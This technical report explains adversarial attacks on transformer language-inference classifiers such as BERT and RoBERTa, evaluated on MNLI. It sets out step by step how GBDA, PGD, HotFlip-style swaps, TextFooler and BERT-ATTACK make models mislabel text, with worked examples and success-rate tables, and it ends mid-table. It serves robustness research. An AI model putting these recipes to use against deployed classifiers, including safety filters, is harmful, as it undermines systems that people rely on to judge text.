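# Adversarial Robustness of Transformer Language Models in Natural Language Inference: Embedding-Space Attacks and Hardware Noise

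## What does it mean to attack a model that judges textual entailment?

In natural language inference (NLI), or textual entailment, a system receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or is neutral towards it. This report covers transformers, neural networks that developers first train on large amounts of raw text and then fine-tune on labelled sentence pairs. They do well on ordinary test sentences, but someone who alters the sentences carefully enough can make the models fail. Research on adversarial robustness measures how easily this can be done.

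This subject combines two lines of that research. One develops attacks that search the vector space in which a model represents words. The other comes from hardware engineering. Some experimental chips compute with analog currents and make small random errors, and engineers have asked whether those errors make attacks harder.

### The sentence pairs

Much of the evidence comes from one corpus, the Multi-Genre Natural Language Inference corpus (MNLI). Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, took premises from ten genres of American English, including telephone calls, travel guides and fiction. They then paid crowdworkers to write three hypotheses for each premise: one that had to be true given the premise, one that might be true, and one that had to be false. The development set includes these pairs:

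| Premise | Hypothesis | Label |
|---|---|---|
| At 8:34, the Boston Center controller received a third transmission from American 11 | The Boston Center controller got a third transmission from American 11. | entailment |
| Met my first girlfriend that way. | I didn't meet my first girlfriend until later. | contradiction |
| I am a lacto-vegetarian. | I enjoy eating cheese too much to abstain from dairy. | neutral |

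The corpus holds about 433,000 pairs, of which 392,702 are for training. Four more workers relabelled each development and test pair, and the majority of the five votes became the official label. All five agreed on only 58.2% of pairs, and individual votes matched the official label 88.7% of the time. One of the four who relabelled the vegetarian pair thought it was an entailment. So the "correct" answer that an attacker tries to steer the model away from is a majority opinion, and on some pairs the majority is narrow.

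### From a pair to three scores

RoBERTa is the most important model here. Liu, Ott and colleagues (*RoBERTa*, 2019) produced it by training an earlier model, BERT, for longer on roughly ten times as much text. Both are encoders, which read a whole input at once and turn it into vectors.

A tokenizer cuts both sentences of the Boston pair into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of about 50,000 entries. It joins them into a single sequence with a special marker at the front and a separator between the sentences. The model then looks up each token's embedding in a table. An embedding is a list of numbers, 768 of them in the smaller standard model size. After this lookup, the input is no longer made of separate symbols, and the model does arithmetic on continuous quantities.

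*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) describes the remaining steps. The model adds a position vector to each token's vector (BERT also adds one that shows which sentence the token belongs to) and passes the sums through a stack of layers, twelve in the smaller version. In each layer, self-attention updates the vector at every position using the vectors at all the others, so "received" in the premise can influence "got" in the hypothesis and vice versa. After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector $C$ at the front marker by a small matrix $W$, which has one row per label. This produces three scores, and the model chooses the label with the highest. Fine-tuning introduces only $W$ as new parameters but also adjusts all the existing ones.

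The larger RoBERTa, with 24 layers, reached a record 90.2% accuracy on MNLI's development set in 2019, against 86.6% for the larger BERT. MNLI appeared in conference proceedings in 2018, and neither the corpus nor the model is a good guide to what the best language models can do in 2026. They serve as a well-studied test case because the weights are public, the labels are fixed, and the smaller RoBERTa is light enough that researchers can simulate an unusual chip running it. Lammie, Büchel and colleagues (2024) did this with a version of about 125 million parameters in *The Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Analog In-Memory Computing*, which *Nature Communications* published in February 2025.

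### The attack as an optimisation problem

An evasion attack alters the input to a trained model but leaves the model unchanged, unlike a poisoning attack, which corrupts the training data. The attacker searches for an adversarial example, which *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2021) defines in terms of a classifier $h$ and an input $x$ that $h$ correctly labels $y$. An adversarial example is an input $x'$ that is imperceptibly close to $x$ but for which $h(x') \neq y$.

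The closeness condition does most of the work in this definition. Anyone can change a model's answer by submitting a different sentence, and the answer ought to change then. An attack exposes a fault only if a typical human reader would still give $x'$ the old label. Written as an optimisation problem, the attacker's task is

$$\min_{x'} \; \ell(x', y; h) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \rho(x, x') \le \epsilon,$$

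where $\rho$ measures the distance between the two inputs, $\epsilon$ is the largest distance allowed, and $\ell$ is a quantity that falls as the model approaches a mistake. Guo and colleagues use the margin loss for $\ell$: the score of the correct label, minus the best score among the wrong labels, plus a safety margin $\kappa$, with anything below zero counted as zero. Suppose the model scores the Boston pair 4.0 for entailment, 1.5 for neutral and −3.0 for contradiction. With $\kappa = 1$ the loss is 4.0 − 1.5 + 1 = 3.5. It hits zero once some wrong label outscores entailment by a full point.

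An attacker's method depends on what the attacker can see, which is why Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, insist that any claim of robustness come with a threat model, a statement of the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. With white-box access, the attacker knows the architecture and weights and can therefore compute gradients, which measure how much the loss would change if each number in the input moved slightly. With black-box access, the attacker can only submit inputs and read the outputs, which are sometimes the full scores and sometimes just the winning label. An attacker with black-box access can still use a transfer attack, building adversarial examples against a model they control and submitting them to the target, hoping the same inputs will fool it too.

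A model's accuracy under attack depends heavily on how much access the attacker has to it. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a network to resist attacks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The network kept 46% accuracy against the strongest white-box attack they tried and 64% against black-box and transfer attacks.

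### Why closeness is harder to define for text

For images, $\rho$ is easy to write down. An image is a grid of numbers, so the size of a change can be measured with a norm, which gives the length of a vector. Mądry and colleagues use the $\ell_\infty$ norm, which is the largest change to any single value. The allowed inputs are then all images in which no value differs from the original by more than $\epsilon$, a set called a "ball" around the original. If $\epsilon$ is small, people see the same picture. The norm only approximates human perception, and Mądry and colleagues say that better notions of visual similarity are worth looking for, but hardly anyone would dispute that the correct label stays the same when the change is small.

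Researchers have not agreed on a substitute measure for text. Guo and colleagues give the example of inserting "not", a one-token edit that can reverse a sentence's meaning. The problem is worse in NLI, because the label depends on the relation between two sentences and can change with one ordinary word. If "third" becomes "fourth" in the Boston hypothesis, the hypothesis no longer follows from the premise, and a model should change its answer. A paraphrase, meanwhile, might replace nearly every word of the hypothesis without changing the label. Counting edits misjudges both cases, so researchers use proxies such as synonym lists or BERTScore, which scores the similarity of two texts using a language model's contextual vectors. Even the human judgment behind these proxies is less firm than the definition suggests, since roughly one in nine votes in MNLI differs from the majority.

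A second obstacle is that tokens are discrete, so an attacker can't move "got" a small step toward "received". Embedding-space attacks avoid this problem by intervening just after the lookup table, where the input has become continuous, in one of two ways.

An attacker can add a free vector $\delta_i$ to $e(z_i)$, the embedding of the $i$-th token, keeping the norm of $\delta_i$ below $\epsilon$. This reproduces the image setting completely, including the norm ball, but the result may not match any text because the embedding table contains only about 50,000 points in a 768-dimensional space. Rounding to the nearest token does not help much. If $\delta_i$ is shorter than half the distance from the original embedding to its closest neighbour, the nearest token is still the original one, and rounding undoes the attack. A free vector therefore tests how the model's layers respond to a disturbance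 that requires access to the model's internals and cannot be produced by entering text.

The alternative is a mixture of token embeddings. Each position gets a set of weights over the whole vocabulary, non-negative and summing to one, and the model receives the weighted average

$$e(\pi_i) = \sum_{j=1}^{V} (\pi_i)_j \, e(j),$$

where $V$ is the size of the vocabulary and $(\pi_i)_j$ is the weight of token $j$ at position $i$. A position might hold 70% "got", 20% "received" and 10% "lost". If all the weight sits on one token, the formula returns precisely that token's embedding, and this gives the attacker a way back to text: adjust the weights by gradient, then choose or draw a real token at every position. GBDA, the gradient-based distributional attack of Guo and colleagues, takes this route. A half-and-half blend of "got" and "lost" corresponds to no sentence either, so the attack still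 has to survive the conversion. When it does, the attacker holds an actual sentence that the model misjudges, which success with a free vector would not have supplied.

### Projected gradient descent

The best-known method for searching a norm ball is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry and colleagues turned into a reference attack for image classifiers. It usually starts from a random point inside the ball and then repeats three steps:

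1. Compute the gradient of the model's loss with respect to the current input.
2. Move every coordinate by a fixed amount $\alpha$ in whichever direction raises the loss.
3. If the new point lies outside the ball, move it back to the nearest point inside.

In symbols, with $L$ for the loss, $\theta$ for the model's weights and $\Pi$ for the return to the ball,

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha \, \text{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right).$$

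Take one coordinate that begins at its original value of 0.50, with $\epsilon = 0.03$ and $\alpha = 0.01$. If the gradient keeps pointing upwards, three rounds bring the coordinate to 0.53. A fourth would make it 0.54, and the projection puts it back at 0.53. (The loss in this formula is the ordinary training loss, which the attacker wants to raise. The "descent" in the name refers to the negative of that loss.)

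A gradient gives only local information, so PGD could in principle stop at a poor solution. Mądry and colleagues checked this on ten images, five of handwritten digits and five from CIFAR-10, by restarting the search from 100,000 random points around each. The runs ended in many different places, but the final losses were all similar. They therefore conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients alone would do significantly better. Their evidence comes from small image networks, and they grant that isolated points with higher loss may exist. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes PGD as the standard benchmark attack for testing defences. PGD cannot run directly on token sequences, which offer no gradient to follow and no ball to return to, but it runs unchanged on free vectors added to embeddings.

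### Counting successes

The attack success rate is the share of a model's correct answers on clean inputs that become wrong under attack. Suppose a model labels 860 of 1,000 pairs correctly, close to the 86.2% accuracy that Lammie and colleagues report for RoBERTa in ordinary floating-point arithmetic. If an attacker alters the pairs and 774 of those 860 answers become wrong, the attack success rate is 774/860, or 90%. The model still labels the other 86 pairs correctly, so its accuracy under attack is at least 8.6%. It is higher if the alterations also correct any of the 140 answers that were originally wrong.

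Leaving out those 140 lets us compare models with different clean accuracy. If a second model gets 820 pairs right, the attack again flips 90% of them, and wrong answers stay wrong, its accuracy under attack is 8.2%, against 8.6% for the first model, so it looks slightly weaker. But its accuracy falls by 73.8 points, against 77.4 for the first, which makes it look stronger. The success rate is 90% for both, and it is sensible to treat them as equally robust. This matters for noisy hardware because noise usually lowers clean accuracy.

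Lammie and colleagues tested how far the attack success rate is independent of accuracy by attacking an image classifier at successive stages of its training. Between 64% and 88% clean accuracy, the success rate stayed between 85.3% and 86.3% for PGD and between 64.0% and 65.2% for a second attack that changes only a few pixels. At 22% clean accuracy, PGD's rate fell to 77.5% and the pixel attack's rose to 71.2%. On the evidence of this one network, the rate is usable for models of moderately different accuracy but unreliable for one that barely works.

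The rate has a subtler weakness at ordinary accuracies, because it is calculated over a different set of pairs for each model. Suppose the second model above is the first one with noise added, and the 40 pairs it lost were borderline cases that the attack would have flipped anyway. Those pairs drop out of the count, the rate becomes 734/820, or 89.5%, and the noisy model seems half a point more robust even though it resists no additional attacks. Random hardware noise can also raise the rate, since a pair may be classified correctly on one pass and incorrectly on the next without any attack. Neither effect is likely to explain a large gap between two models, but either could produce a small one. Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting clean accuracy alongside any result and comparing attacks example by example instead of through averages over the dataset. For two models, the equivalent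 check is to count flips only among the pairs that both classify correctly.

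## How can a gradient attack change text, which is made of discrete words?

A gradient step in embedding space almost always ends at a point that doesn't match any token, so an attacker who wants real text must map back to tokens at some stage. Earlier gradient attacks on text mostly did this after every step. GBDA, the attack by Guo and colleagues, stays in continuous space until the search is over because it adjusts the probabilities of words rather than the words themselves.

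### Choosing swaps by gradient

A miniature version of the problem makes the difference easier to see. Suppose an attacker may change only the verb in "The Boston Center controller got a third transmission". The vocabulary has three words, and each embedding has two numbers: "got" sits at (1, 0), "received" at (0, 1) and "lost" at (−1, 0). The model's margin, meaning its entailment score minus its best score for a wrong label, is

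$$m(e) = 2e_1 - e_2.$$

The margin for "got" is 2, so the model correctly answers entailment. For "received" it is −1, which is an error because the hypothesis still follows from the premise. For "lost" it is −2, but the model should change its answer there, so an attacker looking for a fault needs "received".

The simplest gradient method estimates what each swap would do and makes the best one. If the current token at position $i$ is $z_i$ and the attacker wants to lower a loss $\ell$, the estimated change from putting token $j$ there is

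$$\left(e(j) - e(z_i)\right)^\top \nabla_{e(z_i)} \ell.$$

In the miniature, the gradient of the margin is (2, −1). Swapping "got" for "received" moves the embedding by (−1, 1), so the margin changes by −2 − 1 = −3. Swapping in "lost" moves it by (−2, 0), which changes the margin by −4, so the rule picks "lost". *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) gives this rule in its account of universal adversarial triggers, short strings of tokens that push a model towards a chosen output whatever the rest of the input contains. The idea comes from an older attack called HotFlip.

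The rule takes little computation because one gradient yields an estimate for every word in the vocabulary. But the estimate is a straight-line extrapolation from the current token, and it is exact here only because the toy margin is linear. A transformer's loss is nonlinear between one token's embedding and another's, so a swap with a large estimated effect may do nothing. The trigger method partly compensates by keeping several candidates for each position and searching over their combinations.

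Another early method takes a step along the signs of the gradient, then picks the vocabulary word that best matches the step. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Greedy Attack and Gumbel Attack*, compared it with several alternatives and rated its success rate low. Their own Gumbel Attack already had much of what GBDA would use three years later. They trained a neural network in advance on a collection of texts to choose which positions to change and to give each possible replacement word a probability. During that training, the target classifier received a weighted average of the candidates' embeddings, so gradients could flow from the classifier back to the attacking network. For classifiers that read whole words, the candidates were the 500 most frequent words.

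Once trained, this network needs very little computation to attack a new text, but it does not tailor its search to that text. Yang and colleagues rated its success rate as medium, below that of their other attack, which tries replacements one by one. They attacked convolutional and recurrent networks, the standard text classifiers before transformers. GBDA replaces the trained network with a separate optimisation for each input, and adds penalties for ungrammatical text and for drifting from the original.

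### A table of scores in place of a sentence

GBDA represents its current guess as a matrix $\Theta$ with one row per token position and one column per vocabulary entry. The softmax function turns each row into probabilities:

$$(\pi_i)_j = \frac{\exp(\Theta_{i,j})}{\sum_{v=1}^{V} \exp(\Theta_{i,v})}.$$

Drawing one token from each row, independently of the other rows, produces a sentence. The matrix therefore defines a probability distribution $P_\Theta$ over all sentences of that length, and the attacker looks for a matrix whose sentences tend to fool the model:

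$$\min_{\Theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim P_\Theta} \, \ell(z, y; h).$$

BERT's vocabulary has 30,522 entries, so the matrix for an 11-token hypothesis contains about 336,000 scores. Guo and colleagues concede that this is excessive because most successful attacks change only a few tokens.

At the start, each original token has a score of 12 or 15, and every other token has a score of zero. With BERT's vocabulary, a score of 12 gives the original token a probability of 84.2%, and a score of 15 gives it 99.1%. The search therefore begins with sentences identical or close to the original.

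Gradient descent cannot work on this objective directly, because tokens are drawn from a discrete set. A small change to $\Theta$ shifts the probabilities slightly, but any particular draw either stays the same or switches to another token, so there is no gradient to follow. During the search, the model therefore receives the mixture $e(\pi_i)$ of token embeddings at each position, which changes smoothly with every score.

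### What the noise and the temperature do

An even blend of two words may fool the model although neither word does so alone. GBDA reduces this risk by feeding the model mixtures that lean towards a single token. It adds random noise to the scores before the softmax and divides by a temperature $T$:

$$(\tilde{\pi}_i)_j = \frac{\exp\left((\Theta_{i,j} + g_{i,j})/T\right)}{\sum_{v=1}^{V} \exp\left((\Theta_{i,v} + g_{i,v})/T\right)}.$$

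Each $g_{i,j}$ is drawn from the Gumbel distribution by computing $-\log(-\log u)$, where $u$ is a uniform random number between 0 and 1. Gumbel noise is used because adding it to a row of scores and taking the token with the highest total selects each token with exactly its softmax probability. The formula above, known as the Gumbel-softmax, is a softened version of this draw.

The temperature, $T$, controls how evenly the mixture is spread across tokens. Suppose "got", "received" and "lost" have scores of 2, 0 and 0, and the noise adds −0.3, 1.5 and 0.2, for totals of 1.7, 1.5 and 0.2. At $T = 1$, the model receives a blend of 49% "got", 40% "received" and 11% "lost". At $T = 0.1$, the blend is 88% "got" and 12% "received". As $T$ approaches zero, the mixture becomes a single token and the search more closely resembles the true problem, but the gradient becomes harder for the optimiser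 to use. The code that Guo and colleagues released, Facebook's *whitebox_attack.py*, doesn't set a temperature, so it uses the software library's default of 1. It averages over ten noisy mixtures at every step.

### The full objective

Fooling the model is only one of three terms that GBDA minimises:

$$\mathcal{L}(\Theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tilde{\pi}} \, \ell(e(\tilde{\pi}), y; h) + \lambda_{\text{lm}} \, \text{NLL}_g(\tilde{\pi}) + \lambda_{\text{sim}} \, \rho_g(x, \tilde{\pi}).$$

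The term $\ell$ is the same margin loss as before, now computed on the mixtures. With $\phi_h(\cdot)_k$ for the model's score for label $k$, it is

$$\ell = \max\left(\phi_h(e(\tilde{\pi}))_y - \max_{k \neq y} \phi_h(e(\tilde{\pi}))_k + \kappa, \; 0\right).$$

Once a wrong label leads by $\kappa$, this term is zero, and only the two penalties still affect the text, moving it back towards fluent and familiar wording. Guo and colleagues chose $\kappa$ from 3, 5 and 10 using held-out data. A large lead is useful because the final sentence only approximates the mixtures that the optimiser worked with.

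The second term measures fluency with a causal language model $g$, one that predicts each token from those before it. Its negative log-likelihood is high when the text contains tokens that $g$ considered improbable. For mixtures, Guo and colleagues weight the prediction for every vocabulary entry by its share of the mixture:

$$\text{NLL}_g(\pi) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{j=1}^{V} (\pi_i)_j \, \log p_g(j \mid e(\pi_1) \cdots e(\pi_{i-1})).$$

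The same weights have to refer to the same tokens in both models, so $g$ must share the target's vocabulary. When the target was GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, the original GPT-2 could serve as $g$. For BERT, Guo and colleagues had to train a new causal model with BERT's vocabulary. In one of their examples, a news item about Turkey and the European Union, an attack with the fluency term changed "European Commission" to "eurozone Union", which is odd but readable. Without the term, it produced "Thecom Commission" and "accessrage negotiations".

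The third term is one minus a BERTScore. The model $g$ produces a contextual vector $u_i$ for each token of the original $x$ and $v_j$ for each token of the altered text $z$, and then

$$R_{\text{BERT}}(x, z) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i \max_{j} \, u_i^\top v_j, \qquad \rho_g = 1 - R_{\text{BERT}}.$$

Each original token is matched to its closest counterpart in the new text, and the weights $w_i$ give rare words more influence than common ones. A larger $\lambda_{\text{sim}}$ penalizes loss of similarity more heavily, so the text has to stay closer to the original. Guo and colleagues used values between 20 and 200, with $\lambda_{\text{lm}}$ fixed at 1. On news articles, they found that a higher $\lambda_{\text{sim}}$ made the edits less aggressive but required more attempts to reduce a model's accuracy to a given level.

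Facebook's released code computes the BERTScore over the premise and hypothesis together, which weakens this term for NLI in particular. If the attack removes a word from the hypothesis and the premise contains the same word, the original token can still be matched fairly well to the copy in the premise. Hypotheses often repeat words from their premises, so the penalty for replacing such a word is probably smaller than if the hypothesis were scored alone.

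### One step by hand

This example uses the same three verbs, with starting scores of 2, 0 and 0. To keep the arithmetic short, it omits the noise and the fluency term and uses $T = 1$ and $\kappa = 1$. The similarity penalty $\rho$ is 0 for "got", 0.1 for "received" and 0.9 for "lost".

The softmax gives probabilities of 78.7%, 10.7% and 10.7%. The model receives the blend

$$0.787\,(1, 0) + 0.107\,(0, 1) + 0.107\,(-1, 0) \approx (0.68, 0.11),$$

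with a margin of 1.25, so it still answers entailment and the margin loss is 2.25.

Let $c_j$ be the loss for word $j$, defined as its margin plus $\lambda_{\text{sim}}$ times its penalty, and let $\bar{c}$ be the average loss weighted by the current probabilities $\pi_j$. The gradient with respect to the word's score is $\pi_j (c_j - \bar{c})$. Gradient descent therefore raises the scores of words with below-average loss and lowers the scores of words with above-average loss.

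With $\lambda_{\text{sim}} = 3$, the loss is 2 for "got", −1 + 0.3 = −0.7 for "received" and −2 + 2.7 = 0.7 for "lost". The probability-weighted average is 1.57, and the gradients are 0.335, −0.242 and −0.093. A single step of size 5 (far larger than a real attack would take) changes the scores to 0.32, 1.21 and 0.47. The table also shows the same step without the similarity term.

| Word | Margin | Penalty $\rho$ | Before the step | After, $\lambda_{\text{sim}} = 0$ | After, $\lambda_{\text{sim}} = 3$ |
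|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| got | 2 | 0 | 78.7% | 4.2% | 21.8% |
| received | −1 | 0.1 | 10.7% | 35.4% | 53.0% |
| lost | −2 | 0.9 | 10.7% | 60.4% | 25.2% |

Without the penalty, the search, like the swapping rule, favours "lost", the word that lowers the margin most. Adding the penalty makes the search favour "received" instead.

The attacker then samples a word by adding random Gumbel numbers to the new scores. The first set, 1.5, 0.2 and −0.4, gives totals of 1.82, 1.41 and 0.07, so the attacker draws "got". The model classifies the resulting text correctly, so the attacker discards this sample. The second set, −0.3, 0.9 and 0.6, gives totals of 0.02, 2.11 and 1.07, so the attacker draws "received". This time the model misclassifies the text, and the attack stops.

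It would also have stopped at "lost", which still comes up in a quarter of draws. Guo and colleagues check only that the model's answer differs from the label. They mention that an attacker could filter out unnatural samples at this stage, but they don't do so.

### From the matrix back to sentences

The real attack runs for 100 steps with an adaptive optimiser, then samples up to 100 sentences, stopping at the first that the model misclassifies. This takes about 20 seconds per example. Sampling repeatedly makes the attack much stronger than sampling once. If only one sampled sentence in twenty fools the model, the chance that at least one of 100 will is 99.4%.

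Before testing a sample, the code converts it to ordinary text and tokenizes that text again, because different token sequences can spell the same string. For example, the attack might choose the tokens "jui" and "cy", but the tokenizer would split "juicy" into "juic" and "y". Guo and colleagues found a mismatch in about 2% of tokens. They computed all their accuracies after re-tokenizing, so their figures measure accuracy on actual text.

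In one successful attack on BERT-style entailment, the premise described a man thinking in circles of worry, and the hypothesis said he was getting lost in "loops of worry". The attack changed this phrase to "loops of hell", and the prediction went from entailment at 83% confidence to neutral at 95%. GBDA can only replace tokens like this, not insert or delete them. Guo and colleagues list this as a limitation because it may make the altered sentences less natural.

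### White-box results on MNLI

Guo and colleagues attacked 1,000 randomly chosen pairs for each model. For every attack on MNLI, they report two accuracies separated by a slash. According to the published paper, the first comes from altering the hypothesis and the second from altering the premise. The code also restricts each attack to one sentence by freezing every score belonging to the other. The table gives results for the "matched" test pairs, which come from the same genres as the training data. XLM is a model pretrained on more than one language, here English and German.

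| Model | Clean accuracy | Hypothesis attacked | Premise attacked | Preprint figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 84.6% | 5.5% | 11.3% | 7.1% / 10.2% |
| GPT-2 | 81.7% | 2.8% | 11.0% | 2.8% / 11.0% |
| XLM | 76.9% | 5.4% | 13.1% | 1.3% / 8.4% |

The last column needs explaining because people cite both sets of numbers. Guo and colleagues reported results for BERT and XLM in an April 2021 preprint, then replaced them in the version published that November. In the published version, the attack on XLM was weaker and the altered texts were more similar to the originals. For hypotheses, the similarity score rose from 0.74 to 0.84, where 1 means identical. A heavier similarity penalty would have that effect. The BERT figures changed less, and not all in the same direction. Both versions support the same broad conclusion, but a gap of a few points between two models could easily come from the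 attack's settings.

The code stops at the first sample whose predicted label differs from the true one, so a pair that the model already had wrong nearly always stays wrong. This lets us convert these accuracies into attack success rates. When the attacker altered the hypothesis, BERT's accuracy fell from 84.6% to 5.5%, which means that about 93% of its correct answers flipped. Altering the premise flipped about 87%. On the "mismatched" pairs, from genres absent in training, BERT's accuracy fell from 84.5% to 4.7% with an altered hypothesis and to 11.8% with an altered premise.

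The hypothesis is easier to attack than the premise for all three models, even though it has fewer words to change. MNLI hypotheses average 11 words and premises 21, according to *BERT-ATTACK* (2020). A plausible explanation is that nearly every word in a short hypothesis bears on the label, whereas much of a premise is irrelevant to it. If so, some of the extra successes may be edits like "lost", which change the correct label.

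### Transfer to other models

Once the matrix $\Theta$ is optimised, the attacker can sample as many different sentences from it as they like and try them on another model. Guo and colleagues optimised $\Theta$ against GPT-2 alone, then submitted up to 1,000 samples per pair to other fine-tuned models, stopping when a sample caused an error. The attacker needs only the label that the target returns, not its scores or gradients.

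| Target | Clean accuracy | Hypothesis attacked | Premise attacked | Average queries | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 84.6% | 2.3% | 10.8% | 37 / 133 | 0.75 / 0.79 |
| RoBERTa | 88.1% | 4.1% | 15.1% | 63 / 179 | 0.69 / 0.76 |
| XLNet | 87.2% | 3.9% | 13.7% | 56 / 162 | 0.70 / 0.77 |

XLNet is another pretrained transformer from the same period. An attacker who never sees RoBERTa's weights can make it lose about 95% of its correct answers by changing the hypothesis. Lammie and colleagues later attacked RoBERTa with GBDA in a simulation of analog hardware.

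BERT's accuracy is lower under the transfer attack (2.3%) than when the attacker has its gradients (5.5%). This doesn't show that GPT-2's gradients are better than BERT's own, because the transfer attack gets ten times as many samples. If one sentence in 200 fools the model, 100 draws succeed 39% of the time and 1,000 draws succeed 99%. The transferred hypotheses are also less similar to the originals (0.75 against 0.82), and Guo and colleagues found on news articles that a weaker similarity penalty lets samples transfer better. A comparison between white-box and transfer results would have to hold both the number of samples and the similarity constant.

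The threat is also narrower than "black-box" suggests, because the attacker fine-tuned GPT-2 on the same corpus as the target. Guo and colleagues tested a mismatch in training data between two collections of reviews, where the results varied a good deal, but they did not test one on MNLI.

Against older methods that substitute words one at a time, GBDA's advantage on MNLI is real but uneven. *BERT-ATTACK*, which uses BERT itself to propose replacements, leaves a BERT classifier at 7.9% when it alters the hypothesis and 11.9% when it alters the premise. GBDA's transfer attack does better on both counts and scores higher on similarity. But it needs 37 and 133 queries where BERT-ATTACK needs 19 and 44. (BERT-ATTACK in turn relies on the target's scores.)

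Attacks no longer need gradients to get results this strong. *RL-ATTACK* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train an attacking network, rewarding it whenever the target's confidence in the true label fell. The network cut the accuracy of BERT classifiers on MNLI and an older NLI corpus to about 2% or lower within 20 queries per example. In one case, the attack succeeded by replacing only the full stop at the end of the hypothesis with the letter "g".

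### When the perturbation never becomes text

GBDA uses its mixtures to find sentences. An attack that adds free vectors to the embeddings has no step that turns the result back into words, so it is unclear how well its results apply to actual text.

In *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) made a direct measurement with Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, a small chat model from Meta, on six tasks including ANLI, a deliberately difficult NLI corpus. Their version of PGD follows the gradient itself instead of the sign of each of its coordinates, and its radius $\varepsilon$ limits the total length of the change across all tokens.

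They took one such step with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and then mapped every perturbed vector to the token whose embedding was closest in direction. On all six tasks, this returned the original text unchanged. On ANLI, the average displacement per token was only 0.003, and the original token's cosine similarity exceeded that of the next-closest token by at least about 0.07.

Perturbations of this general kind can greatly reduce a model's performance, even though they would disappear if someone tried to write them as text. In one evaluation, PGD on the input embeddings lowered the average score across the six tasks from 53.2 to 32.3 for a model fine-tuned on the tasks in sequence. The score combines accuracy on the classification tasks with a word-overlap measure on the summaries and headlines.

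The recovery result depends on the budget. A large enough $\varepsilon$ would push some vectors closer to a different token, and Liu, Yu and colleagues caution that mapping back to tokens only describes the perturbation and is not an attack by word substitution. For small budgets, however, the result confirms in practice that rounding undoes the attack. The ball around the original sentence contains no other real sentence, not even a paraphrase or a version with one word swapped.

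Robustness to free vectors therefore does not imply robustness to altered text, or the reverse, because the inputs are different. A model could give the same answer everywhere inside the ball and still fail when "received" replaces "got", or it could fail inside the ball and still classify every paraphrase correctly. Free-vector attacks remain useful for training a model so that its output changes less around an input, which is how Liu, Yu and colleagues use them. They matter less as a threat, since anyone with the access they require usually has easier ways to make the model misbehave.

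A gradient search can still work despite rounding if it accounts for the rounding. Maloyan and colleagues describe PEZ, a method that keeps a continuous vector for each position but rounds it to the nearest token before every gradient computation. The gradient is therefore computed on real text, but the update is applied to the unrounded vector. Because no fixed radius limits how far the vector can move, small updates can add up over many iterations until it is nearest to a different token.

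Successes with mixtures call for the same caution as successes with free vectors, so readers need to know when the researchers counted an error. Guo and colleagues counted errors after re-tokenizing, so their MNLI figures are results about text. A success rate measured on the mixtures or the perturbed vectors is a result about the model's layers, even if the original tokens came from MNLI.

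## How often do attacks succeed, and do the altered sentences keep their meaning?

GBDA computes its gradients in a continuous space. TextFooler (2019) and BERT-ATTACK (2020) replace whole words without using gradients, yet their success rates on NLI are almost as high as GBDA's. People have also judged the sentences these two attacks produce, and those judgments can help show whether a high success rate means that the model is making mistakes.

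### TextFooler

Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, designed TextFooler for an attacker who can submit text and read the model's confidence scores but can't see its weights. The attack proceeds as follows:

1. Delete each word in turn and record how far the score for the correct label falls. If the deletion alone changes the model's answer, add the rise in the new label's score. Rank the words by this number, leaving out stop words such as "the" and "when".
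2. For the top-ranked word, collect up to 50 synonyms, meaning words with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it in a separate embedding table built for finding synonyms.
3. Discard candidates that are a different part of speech.
4. Put each remaining candidate into the sentence and discard it if the sentence changes too much, according to the Universal Sentence Encoder, a network that turns a whole sentence into one vector.
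5. If any surviving candidate changes the model's answer, choose the one that keeps the sentence most similar to the original, and stop. Otherwise, keep the candidate that most reduces confidence in the correct label and move to the next word.

In one example from SNLI, an older corpus than MNLI, the premise described a child holding a beach ball, and TextFooler changed the hypothesis "The child is at the beach" to "The youngster is at the shore". SNLI's premises are image captions.

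The ranking makes the attack much more effective. When Jin and colleagues replaced the same share of words but chose them at random, BERT's accuracy on SNLI was 59.2% rather than 4.0%. The sentence filter has little effect for NLI. Removing it lowered BERT's accuracy under attack on MNLI from 9.6% to 7.9%, and the average similarity score fell only from 0.57 to 0.56. Jin and colleagues explain that the encoder is not very sensitive to changes of meaning in such short sentences. Step 4 therefore does little to protect the meaning, which depends mostly on the synonym list.

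### BERT-ATTACK

BERT-ATTACK takes its replacement words from BERT instead of a synonym list. It ranks words much as TextFooler does, but masks each word instead of deleting it. It then runs the sentence through the original BERT, which was trained to fill in blanks, and takes the most probable words at each position as candidates.

The word to be replaced stays visible during this step. *BERT-ATTACK* explains why with the sentence "I like the cat". If "cat" were hidden, "dog" would fit just as well. Leaving the word in place also lets a single pass through BERT produce candidates for every position.

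The candidate words fit their context but can mean the opposite of the originals, because BERT does not separate synonyms from antonyms. *BERT-ATTACK* describes an antonym filter for sentiment classification but mentions none for NLI, where an antonym can be just as damaging.

### Results from 2019 and 2020

Both attacks used 1,000 test pairs per corpus and targeted a BERT model that scored 89.4% on clean SNLI pairs and 85.1% on MNLI's matched pairs. Each cell gives the figure for altered hypotheses, then for altered premises.

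| Corpus | Attack | Accuracy under attack | Words changed | Queries per pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | TextFooler | 4.0% / 20.8% | 18.5% / 33.4% | 60 / 142 |
| SNLI | BERT-ATTACK | 7.4% / 16.1% | 12.4% / 9.3% | 16 / 30 |
| MNLI | TextFooler | 9.6% / 25.3% | 15.2% / 26.5% | 78 / 152 |
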